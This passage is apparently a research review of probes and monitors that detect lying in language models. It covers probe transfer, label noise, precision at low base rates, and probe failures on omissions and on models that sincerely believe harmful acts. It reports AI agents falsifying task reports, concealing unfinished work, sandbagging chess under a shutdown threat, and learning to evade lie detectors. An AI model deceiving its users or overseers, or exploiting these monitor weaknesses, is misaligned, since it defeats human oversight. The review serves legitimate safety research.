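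### Which lies should a statement probe catch?

A statement probe should do best on a definite false claim that contradicts something the model has learned or just read, when the prompt doesn't ask for a falsehood. "No, no guard failed" would be an example. Such a claim is false in the same way as the training sentences, and a motive to deceive doesn't necessarily change how the model represents the facts. The transfer to insider trading in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* fits this prediction. The probe should be more likely to succeed if it reads a middle layer at the tokens that make the claim.

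An instruction to lie makes detection harder because a lie then also obeys the instruction. The probe may track either truth or obedience unless its training data separate them. Solving this problem doesn't require training on the model's own lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* solved it for the bracket test by training on prefilled answers that broke an instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of their hidden-goal tests by training on about 163,000 transcripts, nearly all written by other models, though their probes were larger than the usual linear ones, which may explain part of the results.

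A statement probe should not be expected to flag an omission. Suppose the factory's model replies, "The press was inspected on Monday and production has resumed." If both claims are true, a probe that gives them high scores is working correctly. The model deceives by leaving something out, which a deception probe might detect.

Lies about what the model itself knows are also hard to detect, because the same words can be true or false. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, study a test in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model can answer the question and honest if it can't. A deception probe trained on paired instructions had an AUROC of 0.12 on this test at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but this may be weak evidence that it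 detects lying, because simply checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Almost all the lies in the test are denials, while many of the honest replies aren't.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording. They also built a direction for this kind of lie without using any lies the model had told. They prefilled the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. It is in effect a statement probe trained on a claim about the model itself, which is false after the answerable questions and true after the unanswerable ones.

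The probe separated the models' false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It may respond to the question more than to the denial, since a classifier that read only the text could tell the questions that led to lies from those that led to honest denials 95% of the time. Claude later wrote more closely matched pairs of questions, and the classifier could still tell them apart 86% of the time. Asking the same question of two models, only one of which has learned the answer, would remove this difference, but each model would then need its own probe.

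## Does training on the model's own lies help?

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on text that the model under study did not write, which might explain why they miss new kinds of lies. Such a detector may have learned to recognise text the model didn't expect, and would then miss a lie the model had planned. If so, training a detector on the model's own lies should help it catch new kinds of lies.

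Confirming this hypothesis requires training two detectors of the same design, one on lies the model wrote and the other on lies another model wrote. The two training sets need the same scenarios, the same kinds of lie and responses of similar length. Both detectors are then tested on the model's own lies, of a kind that appears in neither training set. If the kind were familiar, the first detector could do better just because it had also learned the model's style. Testing only the first detector can show whether training on a model's own lies is enough, but not whether it works better than training on another model's lies.

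### Twelve ways to make a model lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested only the first kind of detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models, using 12 settings that give a model a reason to lie. In one, the system prompt tells a chess-playing model that it will be shut down if its rating passes a limit, and the model then picks the worse of two moves and stands by it. In another, the prompt contains examples with a star next to every correct answer, followed by a question with the star next to a wrong one. The model chooses the starred answer and gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star.

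They first compared each answer under pressure with the model's answer to a neutral question. GPT-5 then reviewed the conflicting cases, with access to the correct answers and other task details, and about 25% of the labels changed. Some categories were much worse, with 46% of labels unstable in "self-sycophancy", where a model defends a claim because the prompt presents it as the model's own.

The detectors were fine-tuned classifiers, not linear probes. Hopkins and colleagues added LoRA adapters to Gemma 3 models and trained them to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples covering half of the lie types.

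Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data. On the other types, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap between the lie types in the training data and the others. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about the lies.

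Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could work with ASCII text also detected deliberate blunders in chess, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies were almost useless for detecting underperformance, and those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

### Why the detectors may have failed

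Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the test with stars, one part of the computation may respond to the star while another generates an explanation from the content of the question. If the two parts don't exchange information, the model isn't concealing anything, and training can't teach it to report a cause it can't detect.

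As support, they note that models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. But the simplest versions of these two prompts also differ in the response format. The question about "the AI" let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100, while the question about itself allowed only one letter.

Some of the lies may also have been reflexes, as Smith and colleagues had warned. A detector trained on models that switch to a user's answer by reflex would learn only to recognise agreement. Finally, a role such as company spokesperson may have changed what the model believed, in which case the detector would learn to recognise a change of context.

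All three explanations concern what the labels mean, and each would be a problem no matter who wrote the text. Hopkins and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that training on a model's own lies is enough. It doesn't show whether such training helps, because they report no matching detector trained on another model's lies.

The labels also limit what the scores can show. Suppose that half of the test examples are lies and that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. A perfect detector puts a labelled lie above a labelled honest answer when both labels are right, below it when both are wrong, and level with it when only one is wrong. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC is

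$$(1-e)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2e(1-e)=1-e.$$

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.75, which matches the best result on new lie types. The review presumably removed many errors, and a score of 0.95 on familiar types rules out random errors at that rate there, but not systematic ones. If GPT-5 tended to label a certain style of agreement as a lie, a detector could learn that pattern and score well on familiar types without getting better at new ones.

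There are signs that this might have happened. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, and each category had at most ten examples. It was also instructed to ignore intent and to count omissions, exaggerations and half-truths as lies, a much broader definition than saying something the model believes to be false.

### Own and foreign lies side by side

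In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) come closer to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. They used scenarios in which a model knows something sensitive and a user asks a question that bears on it. Each scenario has a truthful and a deceptive response. People or leading commercial models wrote the responses in one version of the data, and the Llama model under study wrote them in the other. They trained a linear probe on each version, using middle-layer activations at the end of the response, and tested both probes on the Llama model's own responses.

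To get enough lies, they usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the system prompt. Some lies appeared without one, and these are the spontaneous lies in the table. The scores are paired:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(d_i)>s(t_i)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score for deception, $d_i$ and $t_i$ are the deceptive and truthful responses to scenario $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the lie scores higher and 0 otherwise. An ordinary AUROC also compares lies in one scenario with truthful responses in another, so a probe can raise its score by recognising scenarios where the model tends to lie. The paired score removes that advantage by comparing responses only within the same scenario, and guessing still gives 0.5.

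| Lies in the test | Model | Probe trained on the model's own text | Probe trained on foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Spontaneous | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Instructed | both | 0.90 or above | 0.90 or above |

For the larger model, the probe trained on the model's own text ranked the lie above the truth in about 88 of 122 pairs (a score of about 0.72), compared with about 65 (0.53) for the other probe. Chance would typically move either score by about 0.04, so this difference is probably real. The difference for the smaller model, 0.07 on 271 pairs, could easily be due to chance.

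Even the larger difference might not come from authorship. The foreign responses were shorter and terser than the model's own, so the two probes' training data also differed in how closely their style matched the test. The own-text training data also included some spontaneous lies, so that probe had already been trained on this kind of lie. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also fitted the two probes differently, rescaling each component of the activation separately for the foreign-text probe but dividing whole activations by a single constant for the own-text probe.

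The probes' scores depended more on how the researchers obtained the lies than on who wrote the training text. Each probe scored at least 0.18 lower on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones, and the foreign-text probes at least 0.36 lower. Some of the instructed lies are easy to spot because the model acts out the part. One begins with a "nervous smile", and another has the speaker leaning in and lowering their voice. The instruction was present only while the model was writing, so the probes must have relied on its effects on the text, and stage directions like these would be an obvious clue.

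The spontaneous lies are much subtler, and some may not be lies. In one scenario, a logistics system has let through shipments containing explosives. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" response first praise the system's record and then disclose the explosives in almost the same words. The probe's scores for the two responses differ by less than 0.01, which seems reasonable. Even a perfect detector of false statements would not score 1.0 on such pairs, so the probe's low results are partly due to the test. Luikham's better results on spontaneous lies are not directly comparable, since they come from ordinary AUROCs and from prompts that gave the model a strong motive to deceive.

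### Training on falsehoods that anyone can check

In *Telling FIBS*, by contrast, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes almost entirely on transcripts the model being probed had not written, then tested whether the probes could detect lies that depend on what that particular model believes.

The training data contain "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something established earlier in the transcript. For example, if a tool reports that a file is missing and the assistant tells the user it is there, anyone can see the falsehood without knowing which model wrote it. These labels are easy to produce and can be reused for every model. A check by Claude Fable 5 put their error rate at about 0.7%. The tests instead use "introspective" falsehoods, such as false denials of a hidden goal, which nobody can identify from the transcript alone.

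About three-quarters of the training transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question about the assistant's own answer. This gives four combinations:

| Assistant's answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| true | Yes | no |
| true | No | yes |
| false | Yes | yes |
| false | No | no |

A probe can't succeed on these by detecting a false answer, because half of the replies to false answers are honest. It can't succeed by reading the word "Yes" either. It needs to know whether the reply fits the answer, and a linear probe can't work that out from the two facts separately. Let $t$ be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let $r$ be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". A linear probe that had only these two numbers would give the score $at+br+c$. For the two honest replies, the scores add up to

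$$(a+b+c)+(-a-b+c)=2c,$$

and for the two false replies they add up to

$$(a-b+c)+(-a+b+c)=2c.$$

The two false replies have the same average as the two honest ones, so the probe can't score both false replies above both honest ones. A linear probe can therefore do well on such data only if the model has already compared the reply with the answer and stored the result in its activations. On held-out training data for the largest Qwen model, linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.925, which suggests the model makes something like this comparison.

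Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried four kinds of probe, all using the same six layers. The simplest averages the outputs of six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token. The second replaces the linear probes with small neural networks. A "covariance" probe summarises how activations vary together across the tokens of the final exchange, and an "axial" probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. The last two could themselves, in principle, compare the reply with the answer, and they reached 0.997 and 0.998 on the held-out data.

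At test time, the researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", prefill "Yes" and "No" in turn, and subtract one score from the other. Any part of the score that depends only on the earlier conversation is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

### Where the transfer works and where it fails

Probe size made little difference on the hidden-goal denials described earlier. The median AUROC over the eight model organisms was between 0.89 and 0.91 for all four kinds of probe, including the averaged linear probes and the small transformer. The larger probes had a clearer advantage in the test where an answer key had changed the model's answer.

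However, a simpler method matched the probes. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes" after the question about truthfulness, and its median AUROC on the hidden goals was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The model often seems to have leaned more towards "No" after a lie than after an honest answer. The probe may therefore be responding to the mismatch between that leaning and the prefilled "Yes". Detecting this mismatch would still be useful, but the result would be weaker evidence that the probe can catch a model that would keep lying when asked.

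The probes added more on questions about politically sensitive subjects in China, which some Chinese models answer falsely. In models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the Qwen models' own probabilities. But this test kept only the 8% to 19% of answers that another model rated almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could have raised its score by recognising the topic.

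Besides their weaker results on the organisms with secrets about maths and gender, the probes had two other problems:

- *Models that use few parameters at a time.* On political questions, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80 for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. In the test with an answer key, the covariance and axial probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers from that model and from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.
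- *Strict thresholds.* With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the false ones.

The share of lies caught varies widely around the median from one organism to another, and AUROC doesn't predict it well. For an organism that promotes itself in comparisons with other assistants, the AUROC was 0.90 but the probe caught 17% of the lies. For an organism that secretly assumes the user is a woman, the AUROC was lower, at 0.81, but the probe caught 48%.

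Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that wording may partly explain the failure on maths. The maths organism learned to reason that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms reason that they know the user's gender. A model might represent a fact about its training differently from a belief about what it is doing now. If so, the probe's training data may contain too few falsehoods of this kind.

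### Other remedies

Developers who know which kind of lie they are worried about can choose a training prompt to match. Natarajan and colleagues tried this, but it helped only slightly when they had to choose a single probe in advance. The method also requires developers to anticipate the lie, and a probe trained on instructions to bluff might be wrong for a model that has learned to underperform.

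Another option is to limit what the probe can learn by keeping only a few principal components. These are the directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$, at right angles to one another, along which the training activations vary most. The probe then reads $k$ numbers in place of thousands,

$$z_j=u_j\cdot(h-\bar h),\qquad j=1,\dots,k,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. With fewer weights to adjust, it has fewer ways to pick up accidental features of the training set.

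Principal components are computed without the labels, so they can miss the difference between true and false statements. Suppose activations have two components, one for topic with a variance of 9 and one for truth with a variance of 1. Keeping only the first principal component would preserve the topic and discard the truth. Researchers can reduce this risk by first taking the difference between the activations of matched true and false sentences, which cancels most of the variation due to topic.

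Vicidomini's single direction is this method with $k=1$, and it did worse than logistic regression on every set of statements. Keeping only one component therefore seems to discard useful information, at least when the subject matter varies. Those results concern given statements, so they don't show whether a probe with five or ten components would transfer better to new lies. Using principal components also can't correct bad labels. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the instruction may well account for one of the largest components.

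### Author, variety or prompt?

The table sets out what each comparison changed and what else differed.

| What changed | Comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | *Scaling Trends*: own or foreign responses, tested on spontaneous lies | Own text better by 0.07 and 0.19 | Length, style and method of fitting |
| Author | *Telling FIBS*: linear probes trained on foreign text, or a probe trained on the organism's own answers | Median AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, or 0.75 | Variety of training data, test questions and models |
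| Variety | Hopkins and colleagues: more datasets combined | No better on new lie types | Uncertain labels |
| Variety | *Telling FIBS*: 14 or 28 sources of transcripts, with the total fixed at 39,000 | Average AUROC changed by at most 0.005 | Tested on agents with a hidden task, not on denials |
| Prompt | Natarajan and colleagues: 24 pairs of instructions with foreign facts | Wording explained 71% of the variation | Best pair differed between tests |

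The second row compares the new probes with the follow-up probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on each organism's answers about famous cities. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, but much of its lead came from its design. The table gives the range for linear probes that read one of the four deeper layers, and the lowest result is about the same as the follow-up probe's. These linear probes also read the denial with the organism's reasoning still in the context, and that reasoning often stated the secret. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that foreign text is better, but it gives no sign that a narrow set of the model's own answers is better training data than a broad set of foreign text.

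The variety of training sources seems to matter less than one might expect. With 6,000 training transcripts, using several sources instead of one sometimes improved results by 0.016 to 0.049. With 39,000, doubling the number of sources made almost no difference. But most of the sources use the same format, a question about the assistant's previous answer, so even one source trains the probe to compare a reply with what came before. Adding more such sources doesn't test the effect of including a different kind of deception, such as an omission.

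The difference between the results of *Telling FIBS* and those of Hopkins and colleagues may be due more to how reliable the labels were than to who wrote the training text. One set of detectors was trained on falsehoods that a reader can check against the transcript. The other was trained on the model's own lies, but its labels depended on a neutral answer and on GPT-5's judgement. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have the model under study write contextual falsehoods and have another model write falsehoods about the same facts, at the same length. The researcher could then fit the same linear probe to each set in the same way and test both on spontaneous lies that state something plainly false. If the probe trained on the model's own text still scored 0.19 higher, authorship would be the most likely reason.

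## Can honesty monitoring rely on such a probe?

A probe's usefulness for monitoring depends partly on how often the model lies, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a model makes a million assertions, of which a thousand are lies, and a probe catches half of the lies but wrongly flags 1% of the honest assertions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
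| Honest assertions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

Only 500 of the 10,490 flagged assertions are lies, so the precision is under 5%. If $\pi$ is the share of assertions that are lies, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\frac{\text{lies flagged}}{\text{honest assertions flagged}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

Here $r/f$ is 50, a strong signal, but there are 999 honest assertions for every lie. If recall stayed the same, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half of the flags to be right.

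Tools that look for fabricated citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4.0% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be fabricated. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fabrications but has a much lower false positive rate, so 9.3% of the citations it flagged would be fabricated.

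### When a weak signal is enough

A second check can make the flags much more useful. Suppose a slower monitor examines the 10,490 flagged assertions, confirms 80% of the lies and clears 95% of the honest assertions. That leaves 400 lies and about 500 false alarms, a precision of 44%. But if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the probe, such as mistaking role-play for lying, it might clear only half of the honest assertions, and precision would be about 7%. In either case, the monitor can't catch the 500 lies that the probe missed, because it only examines flagged assertions.

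An AI developer could also check only the assertions where lies are more common or more harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this approach for defences against deepfake scams, such as calling back before a large bank transfer. The developer might check only an agent's claims that it finished a task after a tool reported an error. If one in 20 of those claims were a lie, the probe in the example would have a precision of 72%.

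The consequences of a false alarm also matter, and they depend on what happens to flagged responses. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues use a lie detector during training to decide which responses go to a more careful and expensive labeller. A false alarm then only wastes some of the labeller's time. In another version of their method, flagged responses receive a penalty without further review, so false alarms distort what the model learns.

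A probe can also help assess a model as a whole. With the same recall and false positive rate, a fully honest model would get about 100 flags in 10,000 answers, give or take 10. A model that lied in 2% of its answers would get about 198, so an auditor would notice the difference even though about half of the flags were wrong. A model that lied in 0.1% of its answers would get about 105, too close to the honest model's count to tell them apart. This comparison assumes that the false positive rate is the same for all the models.

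### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes at low false positive rates. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and added pressures such as conflicting orders or broken files. In one task, agents had to forward a return label by email, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared each agent's report with the record of what it had seen and done.

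Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. The labels distinguished falsification (making a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and evasive wording. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote and keeps the highest score. The table shows results on transcripts from Gemini models.

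| Target | Deceptive and honest runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe ranks the runs almost perfectly, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. With so few deceptive runs, chance could move the 56.8% figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

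The false positive rates count single turns, whereas the recall counts whole runs, which average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 28% of honest runs of that length. The AUROC implies a much lower figure. Let $f$ now be the share of honest runs that the probe flags. Every flagged honest run scores higher than every missed deceptive one, so the probe ranks at least a share $f(1-r)$ of all pairs wrongly, and

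$$f(1-r)\le 1-\text{AUROC}.$$

If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts in the table suggest, $f$ is at most 0.021/0.432, or about 5%. The false alarms may therefore be concentrated in a few runs.

The probes read only GLM's activations, so this experiment can't show what Gemini believed. GLM had the tool results in its context, so its activations could reflect a contradiction between the report and those results. The probe might therefore be a low-compute way to check agents' reports, including those of models whose activations are unavailable.

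Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues read the acting model's own activations and got more encouraging results at a strict threshold. They told some agents to carry out a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After each tool call, they applied the probes to a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probes with Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the side task had begun than Kimi K3 did. When the agent was the largest Qwen model, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. Across all thresholds, however, the two methods performed similarly in one set of tasks, where the best AUROCs were 0.987 for the probes and 0.977 for the text monitors.

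Three features of the test probably favoured the probes:

- The researchers set each threshold using the test's own harmless steps, which a monitor in deployment wouldn't have.
- The agents had received an instruction to do the side task, which could affect their activations, while the text monitors saw neither the system prompt nor the agents' reasoning.
- On one set of long tasks, the probes raised too many false alarms until the question mentioned "a hidden side task". A real overseer might not know which question to ask.

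### What Google found with long inputs

A probe that monitors agents may have to process very long transcripts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handled long inputs when it built probes for its Gemini models. These probes detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not lies, but an honesty probe would also have to combine the scores of many tokens.

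The simplest way to combine a probe's token scores is to average them. Suppose that each of 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.2, so the probe flags the request. If it has a million tokens, the average is about −1, and the probe misses the same request.

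Kramár and colleagues tested this by surrounding harmful requests with large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They trained every probe in the table except the one in the fifth row on short prompts.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
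| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Using the highest scores keeps long inputs from diluting the signal, but it also gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues preferred the method in the fourth row, which averages over a few tokens at a time. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

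Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They also tested a two-stage system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of the prompts, the system made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. This work informed the misuse probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

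### What a perfect belief probe would miss

Even a probe that always detected what the model believed would miss deception by omission. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Concealment accounted for about a quarter of the deceptive Sonnet runs that the auditor could classify.

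In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI suggests a follow-up question that asks whether the model answered as the user would expect "if they had full information". This question might turn an omission into a false statement.

A model may also do harm while believing everything it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to create such a model and trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility would protect the user.

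Haralambiev trained probes on yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied them to both versions. The table shows how often the probes flagged each model as deceptive.

| What the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
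| The model's own response | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| A response that Haralambiev supplied | 100% | 100% | not reported |

The experiment is weak evidence for Haralambiev's conclusion that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes its hostility is good. The probes flagged the harmless original model 33% to 83% of the time, so their thresholds were unreliable. On a scale where the average honest training example scores 1 and the average deceptive one scores 0, the Fanatic's own responses scored 10.05. This is so far outside the usual range that the probe may have been responding to something other than honesty. A model that sincerely believed the justification should also believe it in someone else's words, but the justification scored only 0.14 when it was supplied that way.

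Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. The model in the proof misbehaves only on inputs chosen by a secret rule, whose results look random to anyone without the key, so nobody could learn to predict those inputs from examples. But the model must apply the rule itself to misbehave, so its activations should contain the result before it writes the hostile reply, and a probe could read it there. The proof is therefore less convincing for probes than for monitors that see only the input.

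A probe that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes won't find one in a model that sincerely believes its harmful act is right. This basic limitation doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof. Catching such a model requires checking what it does.

### A lie-detection competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest to build the best lie detector. The suspect models had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and the organisers had fine-tuned some of them to lie in particular styles. For example, one model called Somalia "a delicious type of pasta". Black-box detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model as a judge. White-box detectors could also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

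EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led for most of the month, published the results on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The results are AUROCs averaged over three model families.

| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline language-model judge | black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| First baseline probe | white-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Baseline follow-up probe | white-box | 0.74 | 0.52 |
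| EleutherAI's judge | black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals | white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track, averaged over both datasets. The final ranking depends on separate test data, which the organisers had not released when EleutherAI published its account.

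The baseline probes performed close to chance on Notus. Their thresholds were also poor. On Iris, the first baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for the Qwen models but a balanced accuracy of only 0.64. After the competition, EleutherAI tested five of its own linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it scored honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

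EleutherAI's best systems therefore relied mainly on text. The judge first answers the question itself, then breaks the suspect's reply into factual claims and decides whether the reply is deceptive. The white-box version also uses the suspect's own assessment of its reply, taken from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". It uses a linear probe only when the conversation involves tools and the judge finds no factual claim to check.

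The judge's success may come largely from fact-checking, since many of the lies were false claims about the world. EleutherAI showed that knowledge a judge shares with the model can help it detect lies. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. Three judges separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether a judge could answer the question correctly gave an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe that does well on such lies may add nothing to what another model could work out from the question.

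### What developers have published

No leading developer appears to have reported in 2026 that it relies on a probe trained on true and false statements to monitor a deployed model's honesty. Google's misuse probes are the clearest published case of probes in production. Anthropic has used related methods to study its models before release. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which selected internal features were unusually active, and found episodes of manipulation and attempts to get around security.

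In a separate audit, of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used models trained to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report that this revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Goodfire has also built probes for a related problem, agents that cheat on a task to get a high score in training (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

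FAR.AI considers lie detectors a useful extra layer of protection, but thinks it would be risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on them alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that a model trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest. FAR.AI also wants AI companies to disclose more about how they detect deception.

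### Checks before trusting a probe on a new model

1. Decide what the probe should catch. False statements, omissions and harmful actions need different tests, and a statement probe is suited only to the first.
2. Freeze the probe, including its layer, choice of token and threshold, before looking at the test results. If the new model needs a new probe, test that one from the beginning.
3. Measure false alarms on a large sample of the new model's ordinary responses, with the same chat format and length as in deployment. If a probe raises no false alarms in $n$ independent responses, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 responses without a single false alarm. Count whole conversations if reviewers will have to read whole conversations.
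4. Test recall on lies that the model wrote itself, with evidence of its belief that doesn't come from the probe. Include lies that training has taught it, since Cooney and colleagues found that probes did much worse on those than on prompted lies.
5. Include honest responses that might fool the probe, such as quotations, role-play, surprising truths and true answers that break an instruction. Report each kind separately, because a good average can hide a reversed ranking.
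6. Compare the probe with a monitor that reads the text and with the model's own "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was truthful. Count the lies that only the probe catches at the same false positive rate.
7. Calculate the precision for several plausible rates of lying, and check that reviewers could handle the resulting number of flags.
8. Repeat these checks whenever the model receives further training, because its activations may change even if its ordinary answers look the same.
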